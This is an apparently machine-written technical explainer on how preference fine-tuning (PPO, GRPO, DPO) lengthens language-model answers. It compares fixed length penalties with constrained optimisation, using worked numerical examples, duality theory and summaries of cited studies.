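# Fixed penalty weights or constraints: how to train a language model away from an unwanted output trait, with length as the example

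## Why preference training lengthens answers, and three ways to limit it

Preference-based fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers to train a language model that can already write fluent text. People, or other models, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the marked one more probable. The method works well enough to have become standard for chat assistants, but it also produces unintended habits. The most visible is length. After training, a model tends to write longer answers, and the extra words only sometimes add information.

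Length is an example of a *trait*, a measurable property of an output that training should keep low. A trainer can penalize each unit of a trait or set a limit on it. Both methods change the training objective that produced the excess, so this section explains that objective first.

### The training methods and their objectives

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. From these pairs trainers usually fit a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns scores into preferences. It gives the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ as

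σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the fit minimises the average of −log of this probability over all pairs. Nothing in that loss records why y⁺ won. If winners tend to be longer, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, whether or not length had anything to do with the verdicts.

The language model under training is the *policy* π, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Scores are trustworthy only for text that resembles what the reward model has seen, so the objective also charges the policy for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model* π₀:

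maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in early work, optimizes the objective while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

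Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's mean more probable and those below it less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same push. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewards for step-by-step reasoning, derives from this that GRPO encourages longer answers only when correct answers are longer than incorrect ones.

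The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Because the reward is divided by β, a slight bias in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. If β is 0.04 and the reward model adds 0.1 to an answer for 100 extra tokens of no value, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by e^2.5, or about twelve.

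Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for r gives β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the difference between two answers' scores, and putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an objective for the policy itself:

minimise −E log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

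Here E is the average over the preference pairs, so the policy learns from them without generating any answers during training. It still learns any bias towards longer answers in the pairs.

### How Singhal and colleagues traced the extra length

By 2023, several groups had noticed that answers get longer during this kind of training, and had mostly attributed it to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement was due to length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to open questions; Stack, which contains technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains dialogue replies that a model generated under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful.

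Their main analysis sorts answers from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and compares average rewards within each bucket. Answers in the same bucket are close in length, so length explains almost none of the gain there. The rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer buckets, where rewards were already higher. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 in total and by 0.02 within buckets, so about 2% of the improvement was unrelated to length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

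| Singhal and colleagues' results | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 59, 94 | 203, 257 |
| Share of reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 27% | 53% |
| Wins over the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Wins over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

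The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because PPO lengthened answers so much that few length buckets held answers from both before and after PPO, and the comparison depends on that overlap. The team therefore repeated it with the KL weight tripled, which kept the policy closer to its starting length. The WebGPT share was then 15%, still a small minority of the gain. The figure for Stack was high because answers there started close to the length cap, so PPO had little room to gain by lengthening them.

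Another experiment replaced the learned reward model with 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|, which peaks when an answer is L tokens long (156 on WebGPT) and ignores its content. On WebGPT, PPO with this reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward. Its answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 230 for the learned reward. The win rates were also close on the other two datasets.

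The evaluators were 2023 language models standing in for human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may have been biased towards length. But longer text alone was not enough to produce this result. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues guess that the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive filler, led the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

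Changes to PPO, including a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty for length, often made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did but never brought them back to the starting length. This suggested that the pressure toward longer answers came from the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The bias appeared much weaker in the preference data, where always picking the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference in only 56% to 63% of pairs.

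Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through several rounds of reward-model training and found that training amplified a weak link in the data between length and preference. On most pairs the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. Most of the pairs it scored with confidence were ones where the longer answer had won, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won. The model had mainly learned to favor length, and on RLCD, rebalancing the pairs by length did not eliminate this preference.

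DPO also lengthened answers on the same three datasets, raising the mean from 100 to 164 tokens, from 59 to 68, and from 203 to 248.

### Whether current reward models and judges still favour length

These experiments are three years old and used small models, and the picture has since changed, though not in one direction.

A reward model trained in the ordinary way still learns to favor longer answers. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models on human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, then tested them with the prompt deleted or replaced by an unrelated one. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% with the right prompt and from 56% to 65% without it. The preferred answer was the longer one in just under 60% of the test pairs. The models could also judge fluency without the right prompt,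 so this test alone doesn't show that they relied on length, but their scores also rose almost linearly with the number of tokens.

Reward correlates less with length in reward models that their makers have curated against length bias. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports that one such model picked the longest of five answers on 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. With 64 answers to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value, a fraction of what Singhal and colleagues had measured.

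Fein and colleagues also tested reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. They took correct solutions of about 171 words, had a model pad them to about 477, and checked how often each version outscored a wrong solution of ordinary length. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, favoured the padded version. Several newer ones overcorrected, penalising the padded version so heavily that they scored concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones.

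Lamparth and colleagues used one of these newer reward models, from the Skywork family, to train a small policy with GRPO. Without a length penalty, mean length rose from 192 to 204 tokens. This result comes from a single run setting, but the increase is much smaller than the doubling on WebGPT.

Trainers also use language models as judges, which pick the better of two answers, to label preference pairs and to measure progress. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with expert verdicts, and found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the judge's choice. The result holds for one set of instructions, and an average near zero can hide opposite reactions to different kinds of extra text.

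Judges differ in how they react to deliberately padded answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models clearly favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter.

Newer judges penalise padding more than older ones do. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded one answer in each of 500 pairs on mathematics and science. When they padded the better answer, the median accuracy of five judges released in 2026 fell from 97% to 85%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the study, favoured padding instead, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when they padded the *worse* answer. All the judges had instructions to ignore length.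 The newer judges' preference is understandable, since padding does make an answer less clear, but training on their verdicts would teach a policy to be brief.

People still prefer longer answers on average. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. In their statistical model, which also accounts for formatting and judged accuracy, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, and up to 66% on some kinds of prompt. Some reward models and judges, however, now favour shorter answers. A trainer who adds a length penalty without checking which kind is in use may therefore penalise length twice.

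### Useful length and padding

Length is hard to penalise because some of the added tokens improve the answer. Singhal and colleagues' appendix includes an example in which the model is asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model gave a one-line answer, "paper cups and plastic cups", which is wrong. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, explained why in a sentence or two, and then went through the glass, the cups, and the salt and sand that a magnet will not sort. The longer answer is better, but perhaps half of it could be cut.

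Human votes seldom show which half. In 99.3% of the pairs compared in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better, so a preference for length and a preference for quality would produce almost the same votes. *JudgmentBench* later reversed which output was longer and asked the same annotators again, but it still does not treat the result as a pure effect of length, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis. The same doubt applies to the 60% from Arena. That analysis holds accuracy fixed, but an accurate answer can still leave out much of what the user wanted.

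Controlled pairs can separate the effect of length from that of content. Besides his padded pairs, Soumik made 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. All five judges favored the complete answer, choosing it in 88% to 100% of cases. Two of these judges had given padding no credit, so a judge that reads the text can distinguish missing content from missing filler.

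A token count doesn't distinguish padding from useful steps. In a padded solution from Lukassen and colleagues, a book costs $4, a magazine half as much, and a pen $1 less than the magazine. The solution says that the magazine, "interestingly enough", costs half the price of the book, and that the pen "quite simply" costs $1. Deleting those phrases loses nothing. Deleting the step that puts the magazine at $2 saves a similar number of tokens but removes what the reader needs to check the result. A length penalty rewards both cuts about equally, so only the reward model's score can discourage the policy from deleting the useful step. That safeguard is weak if the reward model tends to mark down long correct answers.

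### Three devices

The most direct way to limit length is to subtract a price for every token:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − α · len(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The trainer fixes the penalty weight α before training, and each token lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the reader needs it. Lamparth and colleagues used a fixed penalty in their GRPO experiment. Subtracting 8 reward points per 100 tokens reduced mean length to 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty.

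A trainer who knows the desired length but not the right price can state the length as a constraint:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[ len(y) ] ≤ B.

B is the limit on average answer length, in tokens. An algorithm searches for the penalty weight, a *multiplier* λ, by raising it while the average exceeds B and lowering it while the average is below B. Because the limit applies only to the average, a long answer to one prompt is acceptable if shorter answers to other prompts offset it.

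The allowance can also differ from prompt to prompt, with a charge only for length beyond a multiple k of a reference answer y′ to the same prompt:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − α · max(0, len(y) − k · len(y′)) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

An answer within its allowance receives no penalty, so the model can write a page when a question calls for one, provided the reference answer was a sensible length. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) applies a two-sided version under GRPO. Answers within a band around the reference length receive no penalty. Outside the band, the penalty rises with distance and is heavier for answers that are too short.

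## Deciding between a penalty and a constraint

Before choosing an algorithm, a trainer has to decide whether limiting the trait is a preference, which enough extra quality can outweigh, or a requirement, with a level that the finished model must meet. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) recommends penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements, and argues that deep learning practitioners too often use a fixed penalty when they face a requirement. The length penalty α · len(y) is a fixed penalty of this kind.

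They argue that on some problems no fixed weight leads to the solution of the constrained problem, and that checking whether a problem is of this sort can be as hard as solving it. They also object on practical grounds that a weight sets how the trait is traded off against the rest of the objective, not the level of the trait, so reaching a particular level tends to take several full training runs.

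A constraint also makes it easier to hold the trainer accountable. Anyone with access to the finished model can check whether its mean length is at most 200 tokens, and a trainer who changes the limit to 250 has visibly relaxed it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe answers. Under a fixed penalty, it may end up producing a few in return for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody proposed that trade. This argument is more about reporting habits than optimisation, because a trainer who uses a penalty can still publish a target length and measure the result against it, though the training objective doesn't require this.

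Ramirez and colleagues favour constraints but accept that a hard limit can impose a stricter cutoff than the problem warrants, especially when no clear threshold exists or when the measured quantity is only a proxy for what matters. They accept that fixed penalties fit existing training code, and that moderate tuning often produces an adequate compromise. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that meets a limit on its training prompts may break it on new ones. They respond to these last two difficulties by arguing that a penalised objective is just as noisy and hard to optimise, and that its results need not generalise any better. That is a fair answer when the level matters, but it has less force for a preference, where missing the intended level by 10% does little harm.

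### Length as a preference and as a requirement

For a chat assistant, length is mostly a preference. Nobody can name the token count at which an answer becomes unacceptable, and the right length depends on the question. The Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed suggest that people still like longer answers on average, so shortening an answer saves the reader time but may make the answer less appealing. Token count is also only a proxy for padding. By Ramirez and colleagues' rule, these are good reasons to use a penalty.

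A latency limit is different because an answer's quality can't make up for excess length. If a device generates 50 tokens a second and a product must finish every answer within six seconds, a 330-token answer breaks the limit. Ramirez and colleagues give the similar example of an on-device model that does not ship if it exceeds its latency budget.

A spending limit is also a requirement, but it applies to the total number of tokens, whereas the latency limit applies to each answer separately. If a company pays for each generated token, the constraint E[len(y)] ≤ B limits its spending for a given number of answers, because the total is the number of answers times their mean length.

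### A worked example

A small model of the trade-off makes it possible to compare the two approaches in numbers. Suppose an answer of L tokens earns a reward of

A(1 − exp(−L/τ)).

The reward rises steeply with length at first, then flattens out toward a ceiling of A. The parameter τ measures how many tokens the content needs, and an answer of τ tokens earns 63% of the ceiling. In this example, A = 1. Half of the prompts are factual questions with τ = 20, and the other half are requests for an explanation with τ = 200. The example leaves out the KL penalty, and the policy chooses only the length.

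With a penalty weight α, the policy maximises A(1 − exp(−L/τ)) − αL. An extra token is worth writing as long as it earns more than α. The best length is therefore the point at which the two are equal:

(A/τ) · exp(−L/τ) = α, which gives L = τ ln(A/(ατ)).

If ατ is as large as A, even the first token costs more than it earns, and the best length is zero.

At α = 0.001, the formula gives 78 tokens for a factual question and 322 for an explanation, with a mean of 200. The factual answer scores 0.98 out of 1, and the explanation scores 0.80.

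Now suppose that the trainer doesn't choose a weight but requires the mean length to be at most 200 tokens. The Lagrangian method turns this into a penalised problem with a multiplier λ:

maximise mean reward − λ · (mean length − 200).

For any λ, the best length for each prompt follows from the same formula, with λ in place of α. The mean length is 200 only when λ is 0.001, so the constraint leads to the same answers as the penalty. The multiplier is also about how much the mean reward would rise if the budget were one token larger, which here is 0.001.

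The two approaches give different results when the scale of the reward changes. If A doubles to 2 and the penalty weight is fixed, each answer grows by τ ln 2 tokens according to the formula, which is 14 tokens for a factual question and 139 for an explanation. Under the constraint, the multiplier also doubles, so the lengths don't change.

| Setting | Weight or multiplier | Factual question | Explanation | Mean |
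|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, fixed weight | 0.001 | 78 | 322 | 200 |
| A = 1, mean budget of 200 | 0.001 | 78 | 322 | 200 |
| A = 2, fixed weight | 0.001 | 92 | 461 | 276 |
| A = 2, mean budget of 200 | 0.002 | 78 | 322 | 200 |

Changes of this kind are easy to make by accident. If two reward models rank every answer identically but one spreads its scores twice as widely, switching to that one doubles A. A penalty weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward scores. Lamparth and colleagues used a weight of 0.08 per token, 80 times the weight in this example, yet it shortened the mean answer by only 34 tokens.

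The constraint's stability is useful if A doubled only because the units changed, since readers' needs are the same and the answers should stay the same length. But A might also double because good answers have become twice as valuable to readers. A trainer with a true preference, who knows how much reward a token of reading time is worth, would then want longer answers, and a budget of 200 would prevent them. In practice, few trainers know that value, so a mean budget can be a sensible way to set the weight even for a preference, provided the trainer is willing to revise the budget.

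If the objective includes a KL penalty, the constraint holds the mean length fixed, but other parts of the policy can still change. Doubling the reward and the multiplier while the KL coefficient β stays fixed halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. The policy then drifts further from the reference model, even though its answers still average 200 tokens.

### A problem that no fixed weight solves

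In the worked example, a penalty can give the same solution as a constraint because each token adds less reward than the one before it. Ramirez and colleagues state the general condition for a minimisation problem. If the objective and the constrained quantity are both convex (their graphs curve upwards like a bowl), the constrained solution also minimises a weighted sum of the two, provided the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier.

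Their counterexample does not meet the condition. The problem is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6 this is about 0.64, where cos x is 0.8.

The penalised version is to minimise cos x + c · sin x for some fixed weight c. Its second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is negative inside the interval, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point must be at one of the ends. At x = 0 the sum is 1, and at x = π/2 it is c. The outcome depends only on which is smaller:

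- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit has had no effect.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x takes its worst value.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No weight gives 0.64, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier, which is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.75 for this limit. At c = 0.75, the sum peaks at the desired point, where it is 1.25, compared with 0.75 at π/2. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tried with a Lagrangian method, although it needed damped updates of the multiplier to settle.

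A penalty on the excess alone also solves this problem. The function cos x + c · max(0, sin x − 0.6) has its minimum at x = arcsin 0.6 for every c above 2. Its value there is 0.8, which is less than its value of 0.4c at the far end. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism. The reference-relative budget has this form, since it penalizes only the tokens beyond an answer's allowance.

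Answers can have the same arched shape as the cosine example when their value comes late. A computer program may be worthless until its last line is written. If each token carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to write the whole program or nothing, and no weight makes a half-length program the best choice.

### Why the equivalence mostly survives in fine-tuning

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, rather than choosing one as in the cosine problem, and this removes the arch. Suppose x in that problem may be random, and is π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The average of sin x is then 0.6, as the limit requires, and the average of cos x is 0.4, half the lowest value that a single x can reach within the limit. At c = 1 this mixture is one of the minimisers of the penalised objective. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, in reinforcement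 learning with several objectives, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but only if policies may be random. A policy is Pareto-optimal if it cannot gain on one objective without losing on another.

The theory behind such results compares two numbers. One is the best value that a policy can achieve within the constraint. The other comes from the penalised problem: for any multiplier λ, the maximum of

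E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (E[ len(y) ] − B)

is at least as large as the best constrained value, because a policy that respects the budget loses nothing through the last term. The smallest of these maxima over all λ is the tightest such bound. The distance between it and the best constrained value is the *duality gap*. For a minimisation the directions reverse. In the cosine problem with a single x the bound is 0.4 and the best value is 0.8, so the gap is 0.4.

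In fine-tuning, the gap is zero when every policy is available. Expected reward and mean length are averages over answers, so they are linear in the policy's probabilities. The KL divergence is strictly convex in them, so subtracting it makes the objective strictly concave, with a single maximum. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to reduce constrained alignment to ordinary alignment with a fixed weight. For length, the best policy under a multiplier λ is the exact solution given earlier for the KL-penalised objective, with r(x, y) − λ · len(y) in place of the reward.

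Raising λ makes long answers less probable, and the mean length falls smoothly. It follows from Huang and colleagues' analysis that the rate of decrease is the variance of length among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If β is 0.04 and the average variance is 2,500 (a standard deviation of 50 tokens), raising λ by 0.0001 shortens the mean answer by about six tokens. As λ grows from zero, the mean passes through every value between the unpenalised length and the shortest answers that the reference model can give. Each binding budget in that range therefore has one matching weight, and a trainer who knew that weight in advance could fix it and get the constrained solution.

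*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) sets out the conditions for this result. At least one policy must stay strictly within the limit (Slater's condition), the scores must be bounded, and the reference model must give every allowed answer a probability above zero. Length meets these conditions easily. A cap on generated tokens bounds it, and a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero.

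Huang and colleagues also tested the reduction on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a safety score as the trait. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference model, scored them for helpfulness and safety, and used the scores to compute the multiplier for each of eight required changes in safety. They then trained a model for each multiplier, keeping the weight fixed, with a form of DPO on preferences simulated from the weighted scores. The measured safety gains followed the predictions well and came close to the required levels. The same safety model supplied the training scores and the final measurements, so the experiment is little evidence of how safe the answers really were. It does support the equivalence, and the derivation would be the same for a token count.

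#### What network parameters change

A trainer adjusts a network's parameters and cannot set each answer's probability separately. Li and colleagues note that the objective is concave over policies but not in the parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their answers, and the network may be unable to represent some policies.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap over all policies, even without a KL penalty, so varying the weights and varying the limits give the same set of best trade-offs. It also shows that if a network can imitate any policy to within some error, the loss from using that network grows at most in proportion to the error. The bound is looser when the multipliers are large or when distant rewards count for more.

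Paternain and colleagues use the example of an agent on a grid that has to reach a goal while almost always avoiding an unsafe bridge. The gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly at each step. It grew when they limited the policies the agent could express by making it treat groups of cells alike. They warn that many networks in use are too limited for their theorem to apply, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action. That warning applies less to language models, which output a full distribution over the next token.

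*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) argues that methods which compute the multiplier once, as Huang and colleagues do, fall short of the optimum over network parameters. Its method alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the loss of accuracy from computing the multiplier once can be small, but it covers only one model and one trait. A trainer who computes a weight this way should still measure the length of the trained model's outputs.

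#### What happens without a KL penalty

Even when a zero duality gap guarantees that the two problems have the same best value, a trainer who knows the right weight may not find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base, it must always move to a region. The best policy chooses each available move with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

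Calvo-Fullana and colleagues replace the two requirements with weighted rewards for being in the regions. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and too little in at least one region. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, every place gives the same reward, so all policies score equally. These weights are the correct multipliers, and the best policy is among the tied ones, but the weighted rewards don't distinguish it from the others.

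The KL penalty prevents such ties because it is strictly convex, so each weight has only one best policy. If β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on a single answer to each prompt, unless several answers tie. In that case, the length for each prompt drops in jumps as the weight rises, and a budget between the lengths before and after a jump can be met exactly only by a particular mixture of the tied answers. This matters little for the mean over thousands of prompts, since different prompts jump at different weights and each jump is a small part of the total. It can matter a lot for a single prompt, whose answer may go from a full page to one line after a slight change in the weight.

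There can also be a gap when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must plan for the worst of a range of possible environments. The gap in that example is above zero, and it closes when the range shrinks to a single environment. A model that answers one prompt doesn't face this uncertainty, because each token it writes just extends the text, but one that depends on tools or a user's replies could.

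### Limits that apply to every answer

These equivalences all concern the mean, so they don't settle the case of the product with a latency limit. In the worked example, a mean budget of 200 tokens produces explanations of 322 tokens, all of which exceed a limit of 300. Lowering the mean budget to 188 would shorten them to 300. This works because the explanations in the example are all the same length, whereas some real answers will be much longer than others.

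In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether stricter averages control such outliers. They fine-tuned small models on three tasks: deciding when to call a tool, refusing unsafe requests, and ranking passages for a search query. For each task they compared a fixed penalty, a constraint on the average, and a separate constraint on each training example with its own multiplier. They averaged the constraint measure (lower is better) over the worst 5% of test examples.

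| Mean over the worst 5% of test examples | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Constraint on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Tool calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On the ranking task, Hounie and colleagues also raised the fixed penalty and tightened the average constraint. Larger penalties reduced moderate violations, but neither change removed the largest ones. A single weight applies the same pressure to every example, so training keeps tightening easy cases that already comply and still fails to bring the hard ones into compliance. None of the constraints limited the length of a generated answer. In the ranking task, the objective favored short passages and the constraint protected relevance. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how far the numbers apply to length in preference training.

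A latency limit, unlike most requirements, can be enforced directly by stopping generation at 300 tokens, so that no answer exceeds it. This is simpler than training with a penalty or constraint, and Ramirez and colleagues advise enforcing a constraint directly where the structure of the problem allows it. But the cap cuts off any unfinished answer, so the policy still has to learn to finish in time.

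A cap also doesn't prevent padding below it. In the worked example, with a limit of 300 tokens and no penalty, every answer reaches 300 tokens because each extra token adds a little reward. The factual answer grows from 78 tokens to 300, which raises its reward by 0.02. With both the cap and a penalty weight of 0.001, the factual answer stays at 78 tokens and the explanation stops at 300, where its reward is 0.78 instead of 0.80.

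## Setting a penalty weight by hand

A trainer who uses a fixed penalty has to set its weight α, usually by trial. They choose a unit for the penalty, pick a few weights, train a model with each, and compare the models on length and quality. Training is the slowest step. Singhal and colleagues needed 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs for each PPO run with their 7-billion-parameter models. At that rate, trying seven weights one after another takes three and a half to just over five days.

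### Units, grids and comparisons

The simplest unit is the token, with α as the reward an answer loses per token. A suitable α depends on how long answers usually are. At 0.001 per token, a 40-token summary loses 0.04 and a 400-token explanation loses 0.4. A suitable α also depends on the scale of the reward, as the worked example showed when A doubled.

Dividing the length by a maximum N removes the first dependence. The weight is then the penalty for an answer of length N, and the same weight can carry over from a task with short answers to one with long answers if N is scaled to the typical length for each task. But if N is the cap on generation, doubling the cap halves the penalty per token.

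Multiplying the penalty by the standard deviation of the reward scores keeps the trade-off between reward and length the same when the scale of the scores changes. If a new reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the penalty doubles too.

Singhal and colleagues used both corrections. They added (1 − len(y)/N) · s to the reward, where s is a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards within a batch. The 1 raises every answer's reward equally, so the term penalizes each token by s/N. They set N close to the mean length before PPO, at 50 tokens for RLCD, 100 for WebGPT and 200 for Stack. Each extra token therefore lowered the reward by 0.02 standard deviations on RLCD, 0.01 on WebGPT and 0.005 on Stack.

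Dividing the reward by its standard deviation, instead of multiplying the penalty, also changes the size of the reward relative to the KL term, because the KL weight β stays the same. Singhal and colleagues tried this without a length penalty. On WebGPT, it cut the mean length after PPO from 230 tokens to 128, with a 49% win rate against ordinary PPO. On Stack, it shortened answers by only 8 tokens. A trainer who rescales the reward will therefore probably have to choose both α and β again.

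The weights to try should differ by a constant factor. In the worked example, doubling α shortens each answer by τ ln 2 tokens, whatever the starting weight, until the answer's length reaches zero. Weights of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 give evenly spaced mean lengths of 276, 200 and 124 tokens.

After training, the trainer compares the models on prompts outside the training data. A judge that favours long answers will make every penalty look harmful, and one that marks down padding will make penalties look better than they are. Comparing models whose answers are about equally long avoids most of this problem.

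*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a sweep of penalty weights for a reinforcement learning method that rescales rewards relative to a group of answers. With a weight of 1.0, answers became much shorter but the model improved little on its starting point. As the weight fell, length grew smoothly, while performance rose and then levelled off. At the chosen weight of 0.33, near the point where performance levelled off, answers were still much shorter and the model kept most of its improvement.

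A sweep like this is a search for one weight to use on every prompt. Some methods, such as the adaptive penalty in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), instead vary the weight with the prompt's difficulty.

### Length-regularised DPO

DPO has no separate reward score from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the loss instead. They start from the fixed-penalty objective given earlier, writing |y| for the number of tokens in an answer. Its optimal policy is the usual KL-penalised solution with r(x, y) − α|y| as the reward:

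π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (r(x, y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. If two answers have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model, but one is a token longer, the longer one's probability is exp(−α/β) times that of the other. The length penalty is stronger when α is larger or β is smaller.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

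r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + α|y| + β log Z(x).

As in ordinary DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels between the two answers, and the loss becomes:

minimise −E log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) ).

Setting α to zero gives standard DPO. The penalty adds almost no computation, since the lengths of the answers in each pair are known before training. Other variants of DPO limit length differently, for example by dividing an answer's log-probability by its length.

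#### Why the length term has a plus sign

The plus sign on the penalty is correct because the expression inside σ predicts the annotators' choice. The annotators' reward r still includes whatever liking they have for long answers, while the policy's log-ratio corresponds to r − α|y|, with part of that liking removed. The loss must therefore add α|y| back to predict what the annotators chose.

Suppose the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and α is 0.01. The length term is then 1, so before the policy has changed, the loss already assigns the longer answer a σ(1) = 73% probability of being preferred. Because length explains part of the preference, the policy learns less from the pair.

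Each pair's influence on the policy during training is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the whole expression inside σ. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model and both log-ratios are zero, so σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair in ordinary DPO. With the length term, it is 0.27 for a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser and 0.73 for a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter, so the second pair has 2.7 times as much influence.

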